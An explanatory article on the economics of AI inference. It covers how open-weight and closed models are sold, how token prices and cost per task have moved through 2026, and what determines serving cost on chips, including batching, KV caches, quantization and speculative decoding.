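# Open-weight models and the long-run price of AI inference

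## How AI inference is produced and sold

AI inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or computer code. Companies sell most of it by metered use, roughly as utilities sell electricity, and it already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. Some developers keep their models private and sell access to them. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any firm with enough chips can then sell the output. Open-weight models limit what developers of private models can charge. How much they limit it, and therefore where the price of inference ends up, depends on what inference costs to produce and who can sell it.

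### Tokens, weights and two kinds of cost

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that average a little less than an English word. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion of them (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). To answer a request, a computer uses the weights to calculate the next token from the prompt, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

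Training sets a model's weights. For a leading model, it takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). The developer pays for training once, however many requests the model later answers, so it is a fixed cost. The cost of inference rises with use, because every additional million tokens takes more chip time and electricity.

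Sellers quote a list price per million tokens, with different rates for different kinds of token. Economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft attribute the differences to the computing each kind requires (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Input tokens are fairly cheap because the chips can process a whole prompt in one pass. Output tokens cost more because the chips must generate them one after another. Some models also produce reasoning tokens as they work toward an answer, and buyers pay for those too. Cached tokens, which are input the seller has already processed and stored, are the cheapest. DeepSeek's own off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash, for example, are $0.003 per million cached input tokens, $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and all three double at peak hours.

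### Open weights and open source

Many writers, including Demirer and colleagues, call any downloadable model "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, uses the term more strictly. It requires an open-source AI model to come with its weights, its code and information about its training data, so that others could study it and build something equivalent. Few developers meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Exceptions outside that group include a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code.

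The looser standard is enough for studying prices, because a firm that wants to sell a model's output needs the weights and a license that permits commercial use, but not the training data. Nagle and Yue use this standard because a model with open weights alone already puts pressure on the prices of other models. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term for such models. A closed developer is a company that keeps its weights private and sells access itself or through cloud companies under contract.

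### One request, from buyer to chip

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the assistant assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the project's files and the programmer's question. The assistant is an application, a product built around a model. It sends the prompt over an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The prompt may go directly to a seller of inference or to a router, a marketplace that forwards each request to one of many sellers according to price, speed and availability. The request finally reaches the host, the firm that runs the model on its own or rented chips and sends the answer back.

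Payment goes the other way. Suppose the prompt contains 100,000 tokens that the host has cached from an earlier request and 10,000 new ones, and the answer is 2,000 tokens long. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the cached tokens cost $0.0003, the new ones $0.0015 and the answer $0.0012, for a total of $0.003. The router adds a fee, and OpenRouter, the leading router, charged 5.5% on credit purchases in late 2025. The programmer may never see these charges, because many applications charge a flat monthly subscription and pay for the tokens themselves.

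How much the developer earns from the request depends on whether the model's weights are open. If the router sends the request to DeepSeek's own servers, DeepSeek keeps the payment. If it goes to Fireworks or DeepInfra, two independent hosts, DeepSeek receives nothing, because the MIT License on its weights allows commercial use without royalties. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so other companies can host them only under a contract whose terms Anthropic controls.

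When Demirer and colleagues counted sellers in late 2025, most closed models had only one. Google's Gemini models, for example, were available only from Google. Thirty closed models had two sellers, and most of these were OpenAI models sold by both OpenAI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic's models had several sellers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resold them. Nagle and Yue do not treat such cloud partners as competitors of the developer. This seems right, because a reseller under contract cannot start a price war over a product it cannot get elsewhere.

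An open-weight model can have far more sellers than a closed one. A new host needs chips, a copy of the weights and software to manage the requests, and much of that software is free. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because firms entered to serve open-weight models. By then, 14 popular open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, and a few had more than twenty. Another 137 open-weight models had a single host, so open weights allow competition but do not guarantee it. Hosts arrive quickly where demand is strong. The price tracker ModelIndex, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed 31 providers for that model four weeks after its release, although a few firms appear twice. The providers compete on price, speed and reliability.

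### Cost, markup and margin

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For inference it is called serving cost and consists mainly of chips and power. It includes chips because more output eventually requires more of them, but excludes training because the developer has already paid for it. Markup is the difference between price and marginal cost, as a percentage of marginal cost. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold, as a percentage of revenue. The competitive price is the price that results when sellers of the same product compete, which is close to marginal cost with an ordinary return on the money invested.

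An example with invented numbers shows how serving cost, price, markup and gross margin are related. A host rents a server for $20 an hour and produces 50 million tokens an hour, so its serving cost is $0.40 per million tokens (ignoring its other expenses). It sells them at $0.50 per million, which gives it a markup of 25% and a gross margin of 20%. A closed developer has a model that costs the same to run, but no one else may sell it, and buyers will pay $4.00 per million tokens. At that price, the developer's markup is 900% and its gross margin is 90%.

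| | Host of an open-weight model | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost per million tokens | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Markup | 25% | 900% |
| Gross margin | 20% | 90% |

The closed developer may not be more profitable than the host. If training cost $1 billion, the developer must sell about 278 trillion tokens at $3.60 per million above cost to recover that money. The host has no training cost to recover, but if twenty other hosts serve the same model, none of them can charge much more than $0.50 per million tokens for long, which leaves nothing for training. A developer that gives its weights away therefore has to pay for training out of other income.

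Real accounts are harder to interpret than this. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The difference is 52% of revenue, but this is not a gross margin because, as *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out, the compute costs include training new models. Without training, the margin over the compute used for serving must be higher than 52%, but how much higher can't be calculated from these figures. After all its operating expenses, Anthropic was left with $974 million, or 8% of revenue. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure costs rose to $9.9 billion, and the ratio of revenue to those costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. The research firm Sacra, which compiled the later figures,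 also warns against reading this ratio as a gross margin.

Margins can also differ sharply between layers of the market. Applications buy tokens and resell them inside a product, so high token prices raise their costs, and some have sold below cost. Cursor, a coding assistant with fast-growing revenue, had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning its direct costs were 23% higher than its revenue, The Information reported. A low price for the final product therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the inference was cheap to produce.

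### The main suppliers in December 2026

The main closed developers are the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). xAI also sells closed models. This side of the market has few entrants. Demirer and colleagues counted ten closed developers on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, compared with 75 open-weight developers by the end of the year.

Most of the heavily used open-weight models come from China. DeepSeek is their best-known developer, and its V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in early December 2026. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Suppliers outside China include France's Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia with its Nemotron models and, since the beginning of December, Amazon with Ergo. A company can offer both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, released an open-weight model in the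 summer of 2025.

Any list of current models dates quickly. Ergo was the largest new entry in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, with 2.5 trillion tokens. GLM 5.4 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, MiniMax M4 from another Chinese company and a small model from Alibaba's new Qwen4 generation also appeared that week.

### OpenRouter and the research built on it

Closed developers do not publish how many tokens each customer buys or what large customers actually pay. Most public knowledge of the market comes from OpenRouter, which publishes the prices each model's hosts charge and the number of tokens it routes to each model. OpenRouter gives software developers access to more than 400 models from over 80 providers through a single connection, according to Stripe, the payments company that agreed to buy it. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported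 $7.5B deal* (2026) dates the agreement to August 19.

Demirer and colleagues built the main research dataset from these pages, collecting current ones and recovering older ones from the Internet Archive. Their prices begin in July 2023 and their daily usage figures in January 2025. From April 2025 they also have prices and volumes for each host of the same model, which they need to study how buyers respond when one host undercuts another. To compare models of similar ability, they add test scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The scores cover about half of the models but 87% of the tokens.

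Their second source is Microsoft Azure, which let them track individual firms' purchases from July 2023 through June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's, so a pattern found in both is more believable than one from OpenRouter alone. Azure is also much bigger, processing about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly what OpenRouter handled in that whole year. But Azure offers a limited choice of models, and only Microsoft can grant access to its records. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third has a post at Amazon. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) have since published a version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that draws on OpenRouter.

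Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all language-model inference in 2025. Its weekly traffic has since grown about 29-fold, from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's new market share can't be calculated from this growth alone, because the rest of the market has grown too.

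OpenRouter's traffic is also unrepresentative of the market. Its customers are mostly young companies and app developers. Programming made up nearly half of the tokens in the study by Demirer and colleagues, and role-play and technology made up about 15% each. OpenRouter's data omit several large parts of the market: purchases made directly from Anthropic or OpenAI or through a cloud company, subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use by companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

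These gaps bias the figures in both directions. Router users compare prices, which probably makes open-weight models look more popular than they are among all buyers. Marketplaces also don't count the tokens that companies generate on their own machines, using models whose weights they hold, which makes open-weight models look less popular. The price data is incomplete too, because OpenRouter only recently began to report prices for cached tokens. These tokens are now a large part of the input for coding tools that repeatedly reread the same files, but there is no long record of their prices.

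Vercel, a web-hosting company, also publishes usage figures from its router, AI Gateway, and Kitson (2026) reported them in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert tracks the business performance of three start-ups that host open-weight models (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI) because he has not seen the big cloud companies report open and closed model usage separately. Lambert (2026) wrote in *How big is the open model economy today?* that all the available measures of open-model use are "incredibly imprecise". Published list prices are more reliable, since anyone can check them on the seller's own page.

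## What "the price of inference" can mean, and how each measure has moved

People who disagree about whether AI inference is getting cheaper are often measuring different things. One may use the list price of the best model, and another the average price paid, which is total spending divided by total tokens across all models. Researchers often track the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of performance. A company planning its budget cares most about cost per task, which is the amount it spends on one finished piece of work, including failed attempts.

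All four measures can move differently in the same year. Suppose the best model, A, costs $10 per million tokens and a weaker model, B, costs $1. Buyers send 10% of their tokens to A and 90% to B. A year later, a better model, C, sells for $20, and another new model, D, matches A's performance for $1. Buyers now send 5% of their tokens to C and the rest to D. A task that took 100,000 tokens on A takes 200,000 on C, because C produces longer reasoning.

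| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million tokens | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Average price paid, per million tokens | $1.90 | $1.95 |
| Price of A's level of performance, per million tokens | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost per task on the best model | $1.00 | $4.00 |

The real market has behaved rather like this, although the evidence for each measure covers a different period.

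### The price of a fixed capability

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, made the most careful estimate of how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the cheapest seller. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when the research group Epoch AI tested it. The result is the cost of running a whole benchmark, or standard test, on each model. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

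log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. If c is −1.67 and time is in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it.

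| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software figure is weak because it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold.

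Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues put the range in Epoch's underlying study at 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest input price for a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. A decline of 5- to 10-fold a year would amount to only 25- to 100-fold over two years.

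Part of the gap comes from the studies covering different periods. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November (Du, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2026). Gundlach and colleagues' data begin in April 2024, so they miss that cut and any other changes in the market's first year. Their dataset also includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch's.

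The measures also use different units. Epoch, like Demirer and colleagues, tracks the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues track the cost of completing the test. If the price per token falls thirtyfold but a newer model reasons for longer and so uses five times as many tokens, the test becomes only six times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that the cost falls 5 to 10 times a year is therefore the better starting point for a forecast, though it comes from short test questions and not from long office or programming jobs.

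Prices since November 2025 suggest that the fall has continued. Willison (2026), a programmer who records price changes on his blog, reported that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, five weeks after announcing the model. This is a clear example because OpenAI was selling the same model before and after the cut.

For the most capable models, the trend depends on whether price is measured per token or per task. In early September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost $4 and $20. The per-token price of Astra's level of performance had fallen 60% within weeks. But running Artificial Analysis's tests cost more on Opus 5.5 ($8,708) than on Astra ($5,324). Google's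 Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra's score for $2,407, but its introductory price has since doubled, so the same run would now cost about $4,800.

### The average price paid

Demirer and colleagues calculated the average price on OpenRouter by weighting each model's price by the tokens it processed. Throughout 2025, buyers paid close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, with no clear trend. Over the same months, the score of the model that supplied the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a 0-to-1 version of the Artificial Analysis index. Buyers took most of the benefit of falling prices by using better models instead of paying less per token.

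In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. A change in the best model's price therefore has little effect on the average price.

The OpenRouter average omits discounts on cached tokens, which can matter more for coding agents than anything else on the price list. Willison published his usage of Claude Fable 5 from the day Anthropic released it in June 2026. He used 57.6 million cached tokens, 0.8 million tokens written to the cache, 0.06 million tokens of other input and 0.3 million tokens of output. Fable 5's list price per million tokens was $10 for input and $50 for output, but cached tokens cost $1, so his bill was about $83, an average of $1.41 per million tokens.

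In November, Anthropic replaced the model with Fable 5.2 and lowered the input and output prices by 20%. It also charges only $0.20 per million cached tokens. At the new rates, Willison's day of work would cost about $32, assuming the usual 25% surcharge for writing to the cache. That is 62% less than before, a drop about three times as large as the cut in input and output prices.

Subscriptions widen the gap between list prices and what people pay. In June, Willison estimated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from Anthropic and the same from OpenAI, but he paid each company $100. He noted that large companies could no longer buy such plans.

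Demirer and colleagues' series ends in December 2025. In 2026, the best models have become more expensive at list prices and the smallest ones much cheaper, pulling the average in opposite directions.

### List prices at the top and bottom of the range

Prices for the main models mostly fell before 2026. OpenAI followed GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists the older Opus 4 and 4.1 at $15 for input and $75 for output. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for every Opus model from 4.5 through 5.

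OpenAI's prices then began to rise. *Claude Fable 5 costs $10/$50M tokens* lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15, and GPT-5.5 at exactly twice as much. This matches OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, which prices the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra at $2.50 and $15 and calls it "2x cheaper" than GPT-5.5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, double the price of its Opus models. In September, OpenAI's price page listed GPT-6 Astra at the same $10 and $50.

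The table gives input and output prices per million tokens.

| | Earlier price | Next price | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top model | $2.50 / $15 (GPT-5.4) | $10 / $50 (GPT-6 Astra) | $8 / $40 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic, top generally available model | $5 / $25 (Opus 4.8) | $10 / $50 (Fable 5) | $8 / $40 (Fable 5.2) |
| Google, top models | | $2 / $10 (Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, introductory) | $4 / $20 (same models) |
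| OpenAI, smallest model | $1 / $6 (GPT-5.6 Luna, June) | $0.20 / $1.20 (same model, July 30) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Anthropic, smallest model | $1 / $5 (Haiku 4.5) | | $0.10 / $0.50 (Haiku 5.5) |

Frontier prices rose, but not to a record. Opus 4.1 had cost 50% more than Fable 5, although the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in August that Fable 5 had set "a new frontier ceiling" (Tunguz (2026), in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*). Part of the increase has since been reversed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new price as $8 and $40, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra at its release a week later. Both prices are still well above what either company charged for its best model at the beginning of 2026.

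Google, by contrast, announced its increase in advance. Google Cloud listed Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 through November 30 and at $4 and $20 from December 1. The lower price was a promotion in which Google credited customers with half of what they spent. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, confirmed that the higher rates took effect on schedule. Customers then paid twice as much per token, although Google had not revised its view of the model's value. It plans to do the same with two older, cheaper models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, whose introductory prices end on December 31. Even before these changes, by Tunguz's count, the output price of Google's flagship model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

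At the bottom of the range, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. These prices apply only to shorter prompts. Haiku costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Ember costs three times as much above 200,000, and Luna's input price doubles above 272,000. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as any of the three at their basic rates.

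Du tried to measure this divergence with 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models, which he defines as those below $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. Flagship models, those above $5, showed almost no steady trend. The contrast is believable, but the rates are unreliable because Du sorted the models by price and then measured the price trend within each group. If a flagship's successor costs $2, it counts as mid-priced and doesn't pull the flagship trend down. His leading example of a mid-priced series even begins with GPT-4 at $30, a flagship price.

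A seller can also change what a buyer pays while keeping the list price the same. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it kept the standard rates of Sonnet 4.6 but changed the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The company said the same text would produce about 30% more tokens. Willison tested this on several documents and found 42% more tokens for English, 28% more for code and almost no change for Chinese. An introductory discount hid the increase until the end of August.

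### Cost per task

The price of a finished answer is a better basis for comparing models than the price per token, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same work. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model of similar ability, cost $5 and $30. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argued that Kimi's price advantage was "moot" because Kimi reportedly used significantly more tokens than Sol.

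Whether the advantage disappears depends on which tokens multiply. Take a task that requires 100,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on Sol.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.80 |
| Kimi K3, same number of tokens | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.45 |
| Kimi K3, twice the output | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.60 |
| Kimi K3, twice the input and output | 200,000 | 20,000 | $0.90 |

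If Kimi needs twice as many output tokens, its output costs just as much, but its cheaper input still makes the whole task 25% cheaper. An agent that takes more steps usually rereads more input too. If input and output tokens increase by the same factor, Kimi stops being cheaper somewhere between 1.67 and 2 times as many tokens, depending on the mix of input and output.

Failed attempts also add to the price of each success. Suppose Kimi costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, while Sol costs $0.80 and succeeds 95%. Dividing cost by success rate gives $0.86 per success for Kimi and $0.84 for Sol, not counting the time someone spends finding the failures.

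Stratechery gives no figure for Kimi's token use, but Artificial Analysis's testing bills, which Willison reproduced, support the general claim. Kimi K3's list prices were 30% of GPT-6 Astra's, but the tests cost $3,658 to run on Kimi, 69% of what they cost on Astra. If both models had a similar mix of input, output and cached tokens, Kimi must have used a little over twice as many tokens as Astra. That would be enough to eliminate Kimi's price advantage over Sol, provided Sol used about as many tokens as Astra.

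The comparison soon mattered less. By September OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 and $20, so Kimi K3 was no longer cheaper if it used 1.33 times as many tokens. GPT-6 Sol then launched at $2 and $10, below both of Kimi K3's prices. In October Moonshot charged the same $2 and $10 for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Two closed models can differ just as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens, one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's launch price, but running Artificial Analysis's tests on Sonnet at its highest effort setting cost $7,260, 36% more than on Astra. Two small models, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember, have the same basic price and similar scores, but Haiku costs about $0.25 per task and Muse Ember about $0.12.

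The bill also depends on the buyer's settings, since many models now let the user choose how long they reason. Willison asks every new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum effort. It was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's at high effort but 40% more expensive at maximum effort, despite the newer model's lower list price. These are single drawings, so the exact amounts mean little, but they show that the bill can change a lot even when the price per token barely changes.

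Cost per task has been rising for buyers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, although this estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The increase is compatible with falling token prices. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, reaching the new top score costs ten times as much.

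About half of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending, since scores improved roughly half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software, where the best models improved 12% to 14% faster than models at constant cost. A company that keeps giving AI the same tasks should therefore expect its costs to fall quickly, but one that moves to the newest model and harder work each year may see its bill rise even while list prices drop.

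## What it costs to serve a model, and how that cost falls

The price of a fixed capability can keep falling only if serving cost falls too, since few companies sell below cost for long. Serving cost depends on what a chip costs per hour, how many tokens it can produce per second and how much of that capacity the host uses:

serving cost per million tokens = compute rental rate × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization)

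The compute rental rate is the market price of using one AI chip for an hour. Utilization is the chip's actual output as a share of its maximum output. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second at full utilization, it makes 7.2 million tokens an hour at a cost of $0.28 per million. At half utilization, the cost is $0.56 per million.

### What a chip-hour costs

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on billing for reasoning tokens, calculates the hourly cost of a chip from the server's purchase price. It assumes that a server with eight chips costs $285,000, that networking and storage add 18%, and that the owner spreads the total over five years at 9.33% interest. With maintenance and data center space, this comes to about $1.70 per chip for every hour of the year, or about $2.40 per working hour if the chip is in use 70% of the time. Electricity is extra, but at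 the paper's rate of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running the server at full power adds only about $0.19 per chip-hour, so an idle chip costs almost as much as a working one.

Companies pay very different amounts for the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which uses price surveys from July 2026, puts the cost of Nvidia's older H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) uses Azure's on-demand price of $6.98 an hour for the same type of chip. Rental rates also include a premium when capacity is scarce, as it is now.

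Low utilization can raise the cost even more. Patil sent requests at different rates to an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
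| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The cost falls 20-fold as load rises from 1 to 25 requests per second. It barely changes after that, while users wait longer and longer. Patil's headline range is wider, from $0.21 to $15.25, but it covers different models, one of them on two chips. For any single setup, the cost at one request per second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load.

### Why busy chips are cheaper

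To calculate the next token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its processors, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Hosts therefore process requests in batches, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every request in the batch.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a model of serving cost for Epoch AI around this trade-off. For short prompts on a single chip, the time needed to generate one token for every request in the batch is the larger of two quantities:

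- reading time = size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ operations per second

The 2 is there because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower process determines the speed.

For example, a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, might run on an H100 that costs $2 an hour. Each second, the chip can read about 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about 1,000 trillion operations. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

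| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 206 | 2,060 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 206 | 20,600 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 600 | 104 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

In a batch of about 300 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Batches larger than that slow every user down without reducing the cost. Real servers fall well short of these limits. At its peak, Patil's H100 processed about 18,700 tokens a second, roughly 30% of the theoretical maximum. Two-thirds of those tokens were input.

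A processor uses much more of its arithmetic capacity when reading a prompt than when generating output. Erdil estimates that an H100 uses about 17% when generating output and probably 50% or more when reading prompts. This would make an output token about three times as expensive as an input token.

### Long conversations and fast answers

Batching helps less with long conversations. The model keeps intermediate results for every token already in the text in a key-value (KV) cache, and uses them to calculate later tokens. All the requests in a batch use the same weights, but each has its own KV cache, and the chip has to read that request's whole cache for every new token.

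Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion weights. Its KV cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 36 gigabytes. With more than seven of these conversations in a batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Producing a million tokens requires reading a 36-gigabyte cache a million times, which takes about three hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, that costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and larger batches don't reduce it.

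Model developers have responded by shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses it to about 60 kilobytes per token, which would bring the $6.06 down to about $1, although the compression requires more arithmetic. At a context of one million tokens, the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache memory and 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Hosts can add further savings. Together AI raised the number of tokens that one server could hold in its cache from 1.2 million to 3.7 million by keeping only the parts it was most likely to reuse.

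Generating text faster for each user costs more, because the host divides the model among more chips and runs smaller batches. The chips have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and the time this takes limits the gain from adding chips. SemiAnalysis found that serving DeepSeek R1 on H100s costs $0.59 per million tokens when each user receives 54 tokens a second and $2.18 when each receives 100.

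Guaranteeing fast responses also raises the cost. Patil calculated the lowest cost at which 99% of requests would get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at 20 or more per second. That cost was 13% to 91% higher than the lowest cost without these requirements.

Sellers therefore charge more for speed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced an even faster service that uses specialized chips from Cerebras and generates up to 750 tokens a second.

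### Getting more tokens from each chip

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about 6% of the arithmetic of a conventional ("dense") model of the same size.

A mixture-of-experts design saves much less on memory reads, because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 10 requests reads 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 reads 96%. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that hosts need significantly more users to get the same economies of scale with these models. The overall saving is hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues found that, except at the lowest cost levels, mixture-of-experts models offered much of the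 best value among open-weight models, but they were also newer and may have had other advantages.

Hosts can also store each weight with fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. This reduces the data the chip has to read, at some risk to accuracy. In Patil's tests, going from 16 bits to 8 raised peak output by 31% for a dense model and by 69% and 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. But the chip has to support the lower precision. On the older A100, which lacks hardware for this 8-bit format, quantization made the dense model slower. Erdil's cost model implies larger savings for Llama 3 70B, with the cost per million tokens falling from $0.70 at 16 bits to $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits.

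Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one pass of the large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. If the small model drafts four tokens and the large one accepts each with 80% probability, a pass produces about three tokens on average. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities, so it need not reduce quality. Erdil estimates that it would raise Llama 3 70B's speed from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost. A host that doesn't need the extra speed can use larger batches to lower its cost instead.

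OpenAI reports in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that it used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite its kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips. It says this and related kernel work reduced the total cost of serving by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

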